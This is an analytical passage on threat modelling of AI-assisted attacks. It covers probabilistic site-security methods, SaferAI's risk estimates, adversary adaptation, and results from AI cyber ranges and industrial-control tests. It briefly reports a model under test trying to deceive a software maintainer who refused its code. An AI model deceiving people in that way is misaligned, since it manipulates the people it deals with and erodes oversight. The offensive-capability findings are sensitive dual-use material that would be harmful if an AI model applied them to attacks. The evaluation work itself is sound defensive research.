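Engineers who protect nuclear sites have worked with probabilities for much longer. Bennett (1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (*EASI*), a method for calculating the chance that guards will arrive before an intruder has finished. It is simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

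The method combines detection, delay and response. A sensor that notices the intruder is useful only if the remaining barriers hold for longer than the guards take to arrive. Suppose an intruder has to pass four layers, and the guards need six minutes to respond:

| Layer | Chance of detecting the intruder | Time the intruder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 8 minutes |
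| 3 | 0.7 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 minute |

The second layer is the last one at which an alarm comes early enough to interrupt the intruder. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, calls this the critical detection point. Only detection at or before that point counts, so the fourth layer doesn't improve the chance of interruption, even though it has the best sensor. If the layers work independently, that chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

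A perfect fourth sensor would still leave the chance at 0.8. But if a stronger barrier behind the third layer adds three minutes, an alarm at the third layer leaves seven minutes, and the chance rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.94. If the guards instead take nine minutes to arrive, only the first layer counts and the chance drops to 0.5.

This scheme can also cover deception. Sandia National Laboratories asks analysts to choose whether the intruder uses force, stealth or deceit, and this choice determines the detection and delay figures. If AI helps an intruder talk past the first layer, so that the chance of detection there falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of interruption falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The intruder is then 1.8 times as likely to finish before the guards arrive. The same improvement in deception at the fourth layer would make no difference, because detection there is already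 too late for the guards to arrive in time.

Guards who arrive in time may still lose, so the course multiplies the chance that they interrupt the intruder by the chance that they then stop the intruder. It rates the whole site by its most vulnerable route. The course compares this to a chain being as strong as its weakest link, but the links in this comparison are alternative routes that the defender must protect, not steps that an attacker must complete.

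These calculations are less exact than they look. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson criticise the usual way of estimating delay, which adds up the times for each task and takes little account of uncertainty or of the efficiency lost over a long series of tasks. The course's slides describe its shortcut for rating a single route as "now-discredited" and explain that practising analysts simulate a detailed attack instead. The calculations also handled insiders poorly, because insiders may have the knowledge, access or authority to bypass some layers. In 2007 the course taught students to analyse insiders by hand on worksheets, because its computer models covered only outsiders.

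### Adding networks to the guards' calculation

Gordon and Wyss tested two ways of extending EASI to sites where computers control the locks and sensors. They assumed that the attacker attacks the network first, knows whether that worked, and can completely defeat any sensor or barrier that the network controls.

Their preferred method compares a purely physical attack with one that goes through the network first. Suppose a site stops 80% of physical attacks, so 20% succeed, but stops only 30% of them once the attacker has taken over the network. If the network keeps out 80% of attackers, the combined attack succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A sensible attacker would skip the network, because the purely physical attack has a higher probability of success, 0.20.

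Now suppose AI raises the chance of getting into the network from 0.2 to 0.5. The combined attack then succeeds with probability 0.35, so the attacker switches to it. The digital link is 2.5 times as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker's best overall chance of success is only 1.75 times as high, because the old physical route was already available. Gordon and Wyss conclude that a site must balance its two kinds of protection, since strengthening one achieves little while the other is weak.

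The method treats a failed attempt on the network as the end of the attack, but under its own assumptions the attacker could still try the physical route. If the failure alerted no one, the overall chance of success in this example would be 0.45 instead of 0.35.

Gordon and Wyss's other method multiplies the detection and delay figures by the strength of the network's protection and then runs EASI once. This blends a site whose alarms work with one whose alarms have failed, although a real intruder encounters one or the other. It also leaves out the purely physical attack, so it can't show when attackers would switch routes. They therefore preferred the first method, though neither method includes a person who opens the door for the intruder.

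### The design basis threat

All these calculations depend on who the attacker is. Nuclear regulators define the attacker in advance with a design basis threat, which describes the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries that a site must be able to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides guidance in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021).

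A state first collects intelligence and records of past incidents, discards reports that aren't credible, and describes the remaining adversaries' motives, numbers, organisation, skills, tools and access. The regulator can then give the operator of a high-consequence site a design basis threat, which the operator uses to work out specific attack scenarios and design protection against them. For lower-consequence sites, the regulator may use a more general threat statement to write fixed rules.

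This approach includes human and physical links from the start. The guide tells states to consider planted insiders as well as existing staff who turn malicious or are coerced. It also covers collusion between insiders and outsiders, malicious code that arrives through suppliers, and "blended" attacks, in which a computer attack accompanies a physical one. The Sandia course goes further and puts an insider in every design basis threat. It also reminds analysts that an adversary has to complete the whole mission, so defeating one sensor does not by itself make an attack successful.

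The design basis has an upper limit, because no operator can prepare for everything. The IAEA expects states to identify some threats above that limit and plan for them with the operator's help. It also expects states to revise the threat description when threats change, and to deal with urgent new threats before the revision is complete. If AI lets a small group do digital work that used to require a large one, the group size in the old description becomes a poor guide to what the group can do.

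Models based on a design basis threat suit a few dangerous, well-guarded sites better than thousands of ordinary ones. Wallace argues that they don't meet the needs of community water systems because they depend on characterising an adversary's objectives, motives and capabilities. The attackers who reached utilities' controllers in July 2026 hit some very small utilities, which have no intelligence service to tell them who might want to attack them.

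### SaferAI's nine scenarios

A design basis threat describes what an attacker can do, but not how much of that ability comes from AI. In December 2025 the AI risk organisation SaferAI published the most detailed public attempt to estimate this for cyberattacks. Developers' safety rules mostly depend on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues argue that this test measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They want estimates that can be compared with a limit, as in aviation, where US rules require certain catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

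Their companion paper applies the method to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack:

| Attacker | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Redirect a company's invoice payments by phishing |
| One to three criminals | Steal data using purchased passwords, then demand money |
| One to three criminals | Steal passwords by phishing and sell them |
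| Crime group of about ten | Overload a financial company's online services |
| Crime group of about ten | Hold a small company's data to ransom |
| Crime group of about ten | Hold a large company's data to ransom |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage a smaller electricity utility |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage a large electricity utility |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Steal military designs |

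For each scenario, expected annual damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × the probability that an attempt succeeds × the damage from each success. If 200 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by 20%, the total more than doubles, to about $41 million.

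To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into ATT&CK tactics and keep only those where failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic, assuming the previous one succeeded. The team considered drawing attack trees for particular networks but rejected them because they were too specific, there was too little data, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers.

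The four factors and the tactics form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities at each point depend on the points that feed into it. Its inputs are an AI model's scores on two tests of hacking skill. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. A better score changes the estimates for the links, which in turn change the expected damage.

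No data link puzzle scores to the success of real attacks, so experts had to estimate the relationship. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and then repeat the exercise after the discussion.

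That was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so the nine experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. This produced a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure. Drawing each set of values from one expert preserved correlations between them, since an expert who is pessimistic about one link may be pessimistic about the others.

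### What the SaferAI models found

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose significantly further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. This "current" setting is now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

The count of seven out of nine doesn't measure how common uplift is among cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference.

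Estimated damage fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the fall seems to come from how the experts expressed uncertainty, because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline.

The paper calculates the average for a quantity by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. The average is 40 for values of 2, 10 and 198, but 10 for values of 5, 10 and 15. Losing the extreme possibilities therefore makes the risk appear to fall by three quarters, even though the most likely value is the same.

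The team compared the four factors by dividing the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's increase. If AI doubles the chance of success and quadruples the number of attackers, for instance, the first gets a third of the credit and the second gets two thirds. No factor dominated overall, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that more attempts would attract the police and strain the attackers' infrastructure.

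The paper's summary lists three ATT&CK tactics where AI gave the most uplift: initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (causing the final damage). The detailed results add two more, moving through the network and gaining higher privileges. Uplift varied so much that AI sometimes appeared to make initial access harder.

Scenarios for small and large targets were paired to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of this. In the electricity scenarios, the estimated number of attackers grew more for large utilities than for small ones, especially with the hypothetical stronger AI, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large utilities.

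The human and simulated experts mostly agreed on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so for the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were closer, the simulated experts' estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

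The human estimates also had flaws. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and consider the models more useful for setting priorities and finding where experts disagree. That seems right, although even the rankings need care. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from 2025 AI, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests deception, so the simulated experts had to infer how well a model writes phishing messages from how well it hacks software. Experiments with actual phishing emails are better evidence about that step.

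### Where the insider would go

None of the nine scenarios includes a bribed, coerced or planted insider, or anyone entering a building. People appear as targets of phishing. The two electricity scenarios end with a physical effect, but the attackers cause it entirely through networks. For simplicity, the models measure all harm in dollars, so they don't measure injuries and deaths separately.

Some of the experts argued that the hardest barrier for a would-be ransomware criminal is human rather than technical. Established groups supply the tools and the reputation, and a newcomer has to be accepted by one of them, sometimes after paying a deposit. AI can't easily remove that obstacle. Others replied that newcomers might work alone with old, freely available tools, and the rest questioned whether victims would take an unknown name seriously.

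A Bayesian network can include human and physical steps as well as digital ones, so an analyst could add an insider. An insider could make one tactic more likely to succeed, but may also skip several tactics by already having access. That creates a second route, and the SaferAI models allow only one route through each attack. The SaferAI team suggests joining models together, so that the output of one scenario, such as stolen passwords, becomes the input of another. An insider scenario could feed into the sabotage scenarios in the same way.

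Finding the numbers for such a threat model would be harder than working out its structure. Verizon's breach counts could give a rough starting figure for malicious insiders, but no test score can be used to estimate how much AI helps to recruit them. For now, the estimate for that link would need a very wide range.

### Attackers who adapt

Even a complete list of links with good estimates can mislead, because attackers choose what to do. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) objected to a US Department of Homeland Security formula that multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Engineers developed this kind of calculation for accidents such as pump failures, which don't adapt to a risk assessment as attackers can.

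An attacker might use experts' predictions to choose an attack. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because defenders will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult. The middle attack is then certain and the others impossible, so the attacker's reaction has made the ranking wrong. An attacker who instead trusts the experts and picks the top attack would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

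Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In another example, the attacker can try only one of two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success or B with a 60% chance. The defender can concentrate on one target, which cuts the loss there from 100 to 10, or split the budget, which cuts the loss to 20 at both. The attacker seems sure to choose B, so concentrating the defence there seems best.

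But the attacker may be able to investigate first. If research reveals whether B will work, the attacker chooses B 60% of the time and otherwise falls back on A. If research covers both, the attacker may find that neither will work and give up, which happens 28% of the time. The figures in Brown and Cox give these expected losses:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defender concentrates on B | Defender splits the budget |
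|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 6 | 12 |
| Whether B will work | 18 | 14.4 |
| Whether A and B will work (choosing A if both will) | 34.2 | 14.4 |

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in every row, but the attacker's information differs, and that changes which defence is better. When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget, even though its result is twice as bad in the first row.

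An AI model that supplies only one link, such as target research, may not make any attack more likely to succeed once it begins. But by helping the attacker choose a target, it can still move a defender from the first row of the table to the third.

Past success rates can also mislead. In another invented example, type A attacks had succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so A looks like the greater weakness. But elite attackers had succeeded in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. B was easier for both groups but looked harder overall because the elite attackers had almost always used A. If the defender strengthens defenses against A and drives the attackers to B, more attacks will succeed.

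Barry Ezell, who with colleagues had defended the formula as a useful first indicator, replied in a letter. He argued that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, that small "toy" examples don't prove the alternative would work at full scale, and that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his team had already acknowledged. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

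Both sides have a point about the examples. They prove that the formula can recommend the wrong defence, but they don't show how often it does so in practice or that a government could work out what every attacker might learn. Brown and Cox also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study to claim that experts predict conflicts slightly worse than random guessing. That was too sweeping a verdict on forecasting in general, since Tetlock's later tournaments found people who reliably did much better than chance. But even good forecasters get little feedback on rare attacks.

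The same objection partly applies to the SaferAI models. They keep each attacker in one scenario, although a criminal group that finds small companies better protected could turn to large ones. They also leave out how defenders would respond to AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers, defenders and police constantly adapt to one another, and expect to have to update or retire their models. These omissions matter less for a developer estimating whether AI adds to total harm than for a company deciding which defence to buy, another use the team proposes.

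A design basis threat works better when the attacker can choose between routes, because the operator has to protect the most vulnerable one and nobody needs to guess which the attacker will prefer. Describing the attacker still takes guesswork, and the description has to be updated as AI changes what a given group of people can do.

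## Do capability tests measure single skills or whole chains?

Threat modeling requires estimating what AI can do at each link, and most of the evidence comes from tests of AI models. Many of these tests use separate puzzles that each measure one skill. Others use cyber ranges, where a model has to carry an attack from one step to the next. The best models can now complete long attacks on simulated office networks, and in a few laboratory tests they have reached industrial equipment. However, none of the ranges described here include employees to deceive, insiders or locked doors.

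### Separate puzzles

The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from hacking competitions. The model gets a small, isolated system with a weakness and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag) to show that it found the weakness. These challenges are cheap to run and easy to mark.

Scores have risen so fast that some well-known test sets can now barely distinguish the strongest models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the top score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Anthropic's Mythos later became the first model to solve every task, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Cybench is one of the two tests behind SaferAI's damage estimates. The strongest setting in those estimates was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests, which Mythos has now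 done for Cybench.

Irregular, which builds security tests for AI models, saw the same rise on its private puzzles. On the hardest ones, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular nevertheless judged that models could not yet run an intrusion by themselves and that long chains were still "an effective barrier". Models lost track of the plan over thousands of actions, forgot what they had learned about the network, and could not reliably abandon an approach that had failed.

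That was a fair description of late 2025, and it explains why a good puzzle score was weak evidence about a whole attack. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, without retries, will finish only 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, it will finish 72%. But a real agent can often retry a failed step, and then this calculation is too pessimistic. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the UK's AI Security Institute gave the limits of such puzzles as a reason for building ranges.

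### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues instead kept the separate tests but used whole attack chains to decide which tests matter. Their framework has four stages.

The first step is to collect typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues combined the 12,000 observed attempts to use AI, which came from more than 20 countries, with Google's records of other cyber incidents. From these they identified seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a service until it stops working) and the interception of messages between two parties. They favoured attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They compare the result to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. An evaluator can estimate the cost of the same attacks with each new model and see whether it is falling.

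In the second stage, evaluators search for bottlenecks, using breach records and experts' cost estimates. In the third, they devise a test for each bottleneck and measure how far AI reduces its cost. They can compare the AI's time with a person's, count how often the AI succeeds, estimate how much expertise its user still needs, and check whether it can repeat the task against many targets. In the fourth, they run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

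The choice of link matters for cost as well as time. If AI halves the cost of a link that accounts for a tenth of the total, the whole attack becomes only 5% cheaper. An evaluator could see an impressive score on a test of that link and learn almost nothing about the attack.

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company. It solved 11: both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. Later models have done far better on challenges of this kind.

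Their criticism of other tests has stayed relevant longer. They argued that evaluators had mostly tested whether AI could exploit software flaws and had neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a compromised system, although AI also showed promise at these.

However, a defender cannot tell from 11 solved puzzles out of 50 how much cheaper any of the seven attacks became. The bottleneck also moves once AI has made the most expensive link cheap, so the tests should then turn to the other links. Rodriguez and colleagues expect to keep updating the chains and bottlenecks for this reason. Their approach is still better than a range for assessing how AI could help an attacker with one link, because in a range the AI has to do everything.

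### From 22 steps to a finished attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built two cyber ranges that became a common reference for progress. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and both attacks begin with the intruder already inside the network.

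*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gave the first detailed results in March 2026, comparing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each run had a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the office attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

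The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI equated that to about six of the expert's 14 hours, so more than half of the work remained. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

These figures were out of date within two months. In April, AISI published results showing that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

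Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with a rate of about 7% to 65%. It is clearer that both models could finish an attack that no model had finished in March. The success on Cooling Tower came from an updated version of a model AISI had already tested, so a developer who relies on a test of an early version may misjudge what a later one can do.

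Cooling Tower's earlier scores did not measure the models' skill at attacking industrial control systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck on the office-network steps, before they reached the control system. Someone who saw only the final score might have concluded that the models lacked this skill.

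GPT-5.5's results on the two kinds of test also differed widely. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it solved 71.4% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks but completed The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts (AISI's May figure is three of ten). A company that saw only the first result would have expected a more reliable attacker, though the second alone might have hidden the model's skill at individual links.

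The separate tasks were also becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores below 100%, and it acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. Even with that limit, it estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

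### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a route planted by its builders, so critics could still object that it was guaranteed to be solvable. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took control of the target company's research systems without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6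 Sol failed every time.

The five hours in Constantin's headline is presumably the time of the fastest run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model took just over a third of the time and cost about 40% as much.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and several Chinese models, separates shorter web tasks from longer attacks across a company's internal computers. It allows up to 150 actions for the web tasks and 500 for the longer attacks, but stops every task after two hours. If AISI had used the same time limit on Zero Energy, the typical successful run would have counted as a failure.

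A mistake in the range's configuration let the models skip the intended first link and reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outer ones. The models still had to get through a hardened network, which is the more surprising part of the achievement, but AISI's runs don't show that they would have got in from outside.

The newest public results for Cooling Tower appear to be from May. They don't cover the GPT-6 models, and Zero Energy has no industrial equipment. The strongest evidence of how late-2026 models perform on the industrial links therefore comes from private companies.

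### Plans, controllers and moving equipment

Frenos sells software that simulates break-ins at industrial sites (CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*). In October 2026 the company published a study of how well ten AI models plan such attacks. The models received information about a possible target and had to plan the steps to a given objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

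Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also placed at the frontier, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) beat those three with 36.2%, while the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

It is odd that a downloadable model beat three frontier models. The frontier models may have scored lower because some refused to help, which would reflect their safeguards rather than their ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check.

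Writing a plan also doesn't test whether a model can execute it. The model never has to log in, no equipment responds to its mistakes, and a false assumption about the fourth step doesn't stop it from finishing the plan. However, a planner can fail where an agent on a live system would succeed, because the agent sees that a step has failed and can try something else. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a relatively simple setup and that a better one could have given the models an edge. The planning scores therefore don't give even an upper limit on what the same models could carry out.

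Forescout, another security company, tested a single technical link on real hardware. Its researchers had a working attack on one industrial controller and used Claude to adapt it to a different controller from the same manufacturer. This took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The researchers had to steer Claude past dead ends and false leads. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, adds that the work took place in a test environment and that significant obstacles would remain without such guidance.

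The test also destroyed a piece of hardware by accident, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). This was a physical effect, but it shows poor control as much as power. It might satisfy an attacker who only wants to break something, but one who needs a machine to behave in a particular way would have lost the device and learned little about the industrial process behind it. Forescout judges that the barrier is high today but expects it to fall, as it has for ordinary software. Because the experts guided so much of the work, the test is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that it can replace them.

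In October, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, reported on industrial attack tests in its isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised system at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment.

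This sequence was executed, so it is stronger evidence than a plan. It also weakens the argument that industrial systems are safe because they are unfamiliar, which the failed Monterrey intrusion might have seemed to support. But Booz Allen set the objectives, so a perfect score partly reflects how hard it made them. Moving equipment in a laboratory also falls short of damaging a plant that has safety systems and operators.

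*PLCBench* (2026), an academic test, measures whether an AI agent can turn access to a controller into a sustained physical effect. A controller may accept an attacker's command without any lasting result, because the command is irrelevant to the process, the controller's own program overwrites it, or the effect is too weak to last. A test that counted accepted commands would therefore give a higher score for the same behaviour.

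Another academic test, *CritBench* (2026), returns to separate tasks, testing five models on 81 of them in simulated electricity substations. The easier tasks mostly involve finding and collecting information, and the harder ones involve avoiding detection or changing the physical process. Separate tasks can show evaluators which industrial links are hard for a model even if it would never have reached the substation unaided, which Cooling Tower's early scores did not show.

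Real incidents suggest that the last links deserve this attention. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached machinery. In one of these, an intruder destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) concludes from Kaspersky's roundup that the damaging attacks differed from the rest in how well the attacker understood the machinery. Tests that stop at the control network will not show whether AI can supply that understanding.

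### What the tests leave out

The tests begin and end at different places, so their success rates are not comparable.

| Test | What the AI has at the start | What it has to achieve | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Access to the office network | A 32-step office attack | A simulated network |
| Cooling Tower | Access to the network | A seven-step industrial attack | A simulated network and control system |
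| Zero Energy | A network connection but no account | Control of the research systems | A simulated, hardened network |
| Frenos | Information about a target | A complete attack plan | Nothing |
| Forescout | A working attack on a similar controller, and expert guidance | The same attack on a second controller | A real controller |
| Booz Allen | A compromised system at the edge of the network | The objectives of eight scenarios | Real equipment in a laboratory |

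AISI's ranges leave out active defenders. AISI acknowledges that the earlier ones had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI responds to suspicious activity. AISI also switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network is small and tidy, and it has none of the cloud services that most real organisations use.

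The ranges contain no staff either, so a model can't telephone the help desk, and nobody opens or reports its emails. The closest any of these evaluations came to deceiving a person was unplanned. In July 2026, a model under test tried to deceive the maintainer of an outside software project, who refused to approve its code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The tests include no human insiders, but AISI's first two ranges partly account for them by starting with network access, which a deceived employee or a planted worker would provide. This starting point makes the test too easy to represent an attacker who has no way in, but it is about right for the North Korean scheme, whose workers receive a company account on their first day.

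These ranges do not test physical presence. Each is built with a network route to the goal. Natanz reportedly had no such route, so somebody had to carry the code inside. A model could score perfectly on all of these ranges and be no closer to completing that link.

### Do the results overstate or understate the danger?

The main argument that range tests overstate attack capability is that ranges have no defenders. A failed attempt in a range costs only money. At a 30% success rate, like that of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, an attacker with ten attempts and no risk of detection would succeed at least once 97% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker would eventually succeed only 46% of the time. If each failure has a 90% chance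 of alerting them, the figure falls to 32%, barely above the 30% for a single attempt. These detection rates are invented, but they show how much detection, which the range does not simulate, could reduce an attacker's chance of success.

AISI also tested the GPT-6 models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure what a criminal could do today with a normal account, where the safeguards are on.

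Other features of the tests make the danger look smaller than it is. Larger token budgets kept improving results on AISI's first ranges at every size AISI tried, and an attacker can spend more than a tester. Better software around the model, or a human steering it, could also improve the Zero Energy results. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Measuring that requires trials with people, such as the one in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

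That omission matters most when AI supplies only one link. Suppose a chain has links A, B and C, and a model succeeds at A and C 90% of the time but at B only 5% of the time. Alone, it completes the chain in about 4% of runs, and a tester might call it harmless. People who can do B 90% of the time, but can't do A or C, could work with the model and complete the chain about 73% of the time. Irregular describes how people and a frontier model divided the work in GTG-1002, an intrusion campaign disclosed in 2025. The model helped with reconnaissance, writing attack code and handling data, while people chose the targets, checked its work and made the important decisions.

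The balance depends on the target. A large company with a security team watching its network is harder to attack than anything in these tests, so the success rates are probably too high for it. A small water utility may have nobody watching. The American utilities that lost control of their equipment in July 2026 appear to have had much weaker defences than Zero Energy's. A range without defenders is fairly realistic for them, and the more important uncertainty is whether an attacker could turn access into physical harm.

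Leaving out the human and physical links can skew a range score in either direction. The score overstates the chance that AI could complete an attack alone if the attack needs someone on site. But it may understate what AI adds when the attackers already have that person, because they need AI for only part of the attack.

AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should make the scores for whole digital attacks more realistic. It would also help to start models at each link in turn, with the earlier links complete, and publish a success rate for each. Cooling Tower's early results would then have shown whether models could handle the control system, even though they were getting stuck in the office network. An analyst could combine these rates with what a particular group can already do, which a single score for the whole chain does not allow.

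## How can a test include the people in the chain?

The cyber ranges tested models working alone, but people did part of the work in the known attacks. A test of such a chain has to measure what people and a model achieve together, and it may also have to include the people the attacker deceives. Researchers can choose from four designs, but none can measure a whole cyber-physical chain by itself.

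| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of people with and without AI | Whether AI caused a difference | Small effects on rare successes, unless the trial is very large |
| Test of one link, assuming the others succeed | How often that link works | Whether a real attacker would get that far |
| Authorised exercise with social, physical and digital steps | Whether a route works against real staff and buildings | How much AI adds, unless some testers work without it |
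| Expert judgement joining separate results | An estimate for the whole chain, including links nobody can test | Whether the estimate is right |

### Novices in a laboratory

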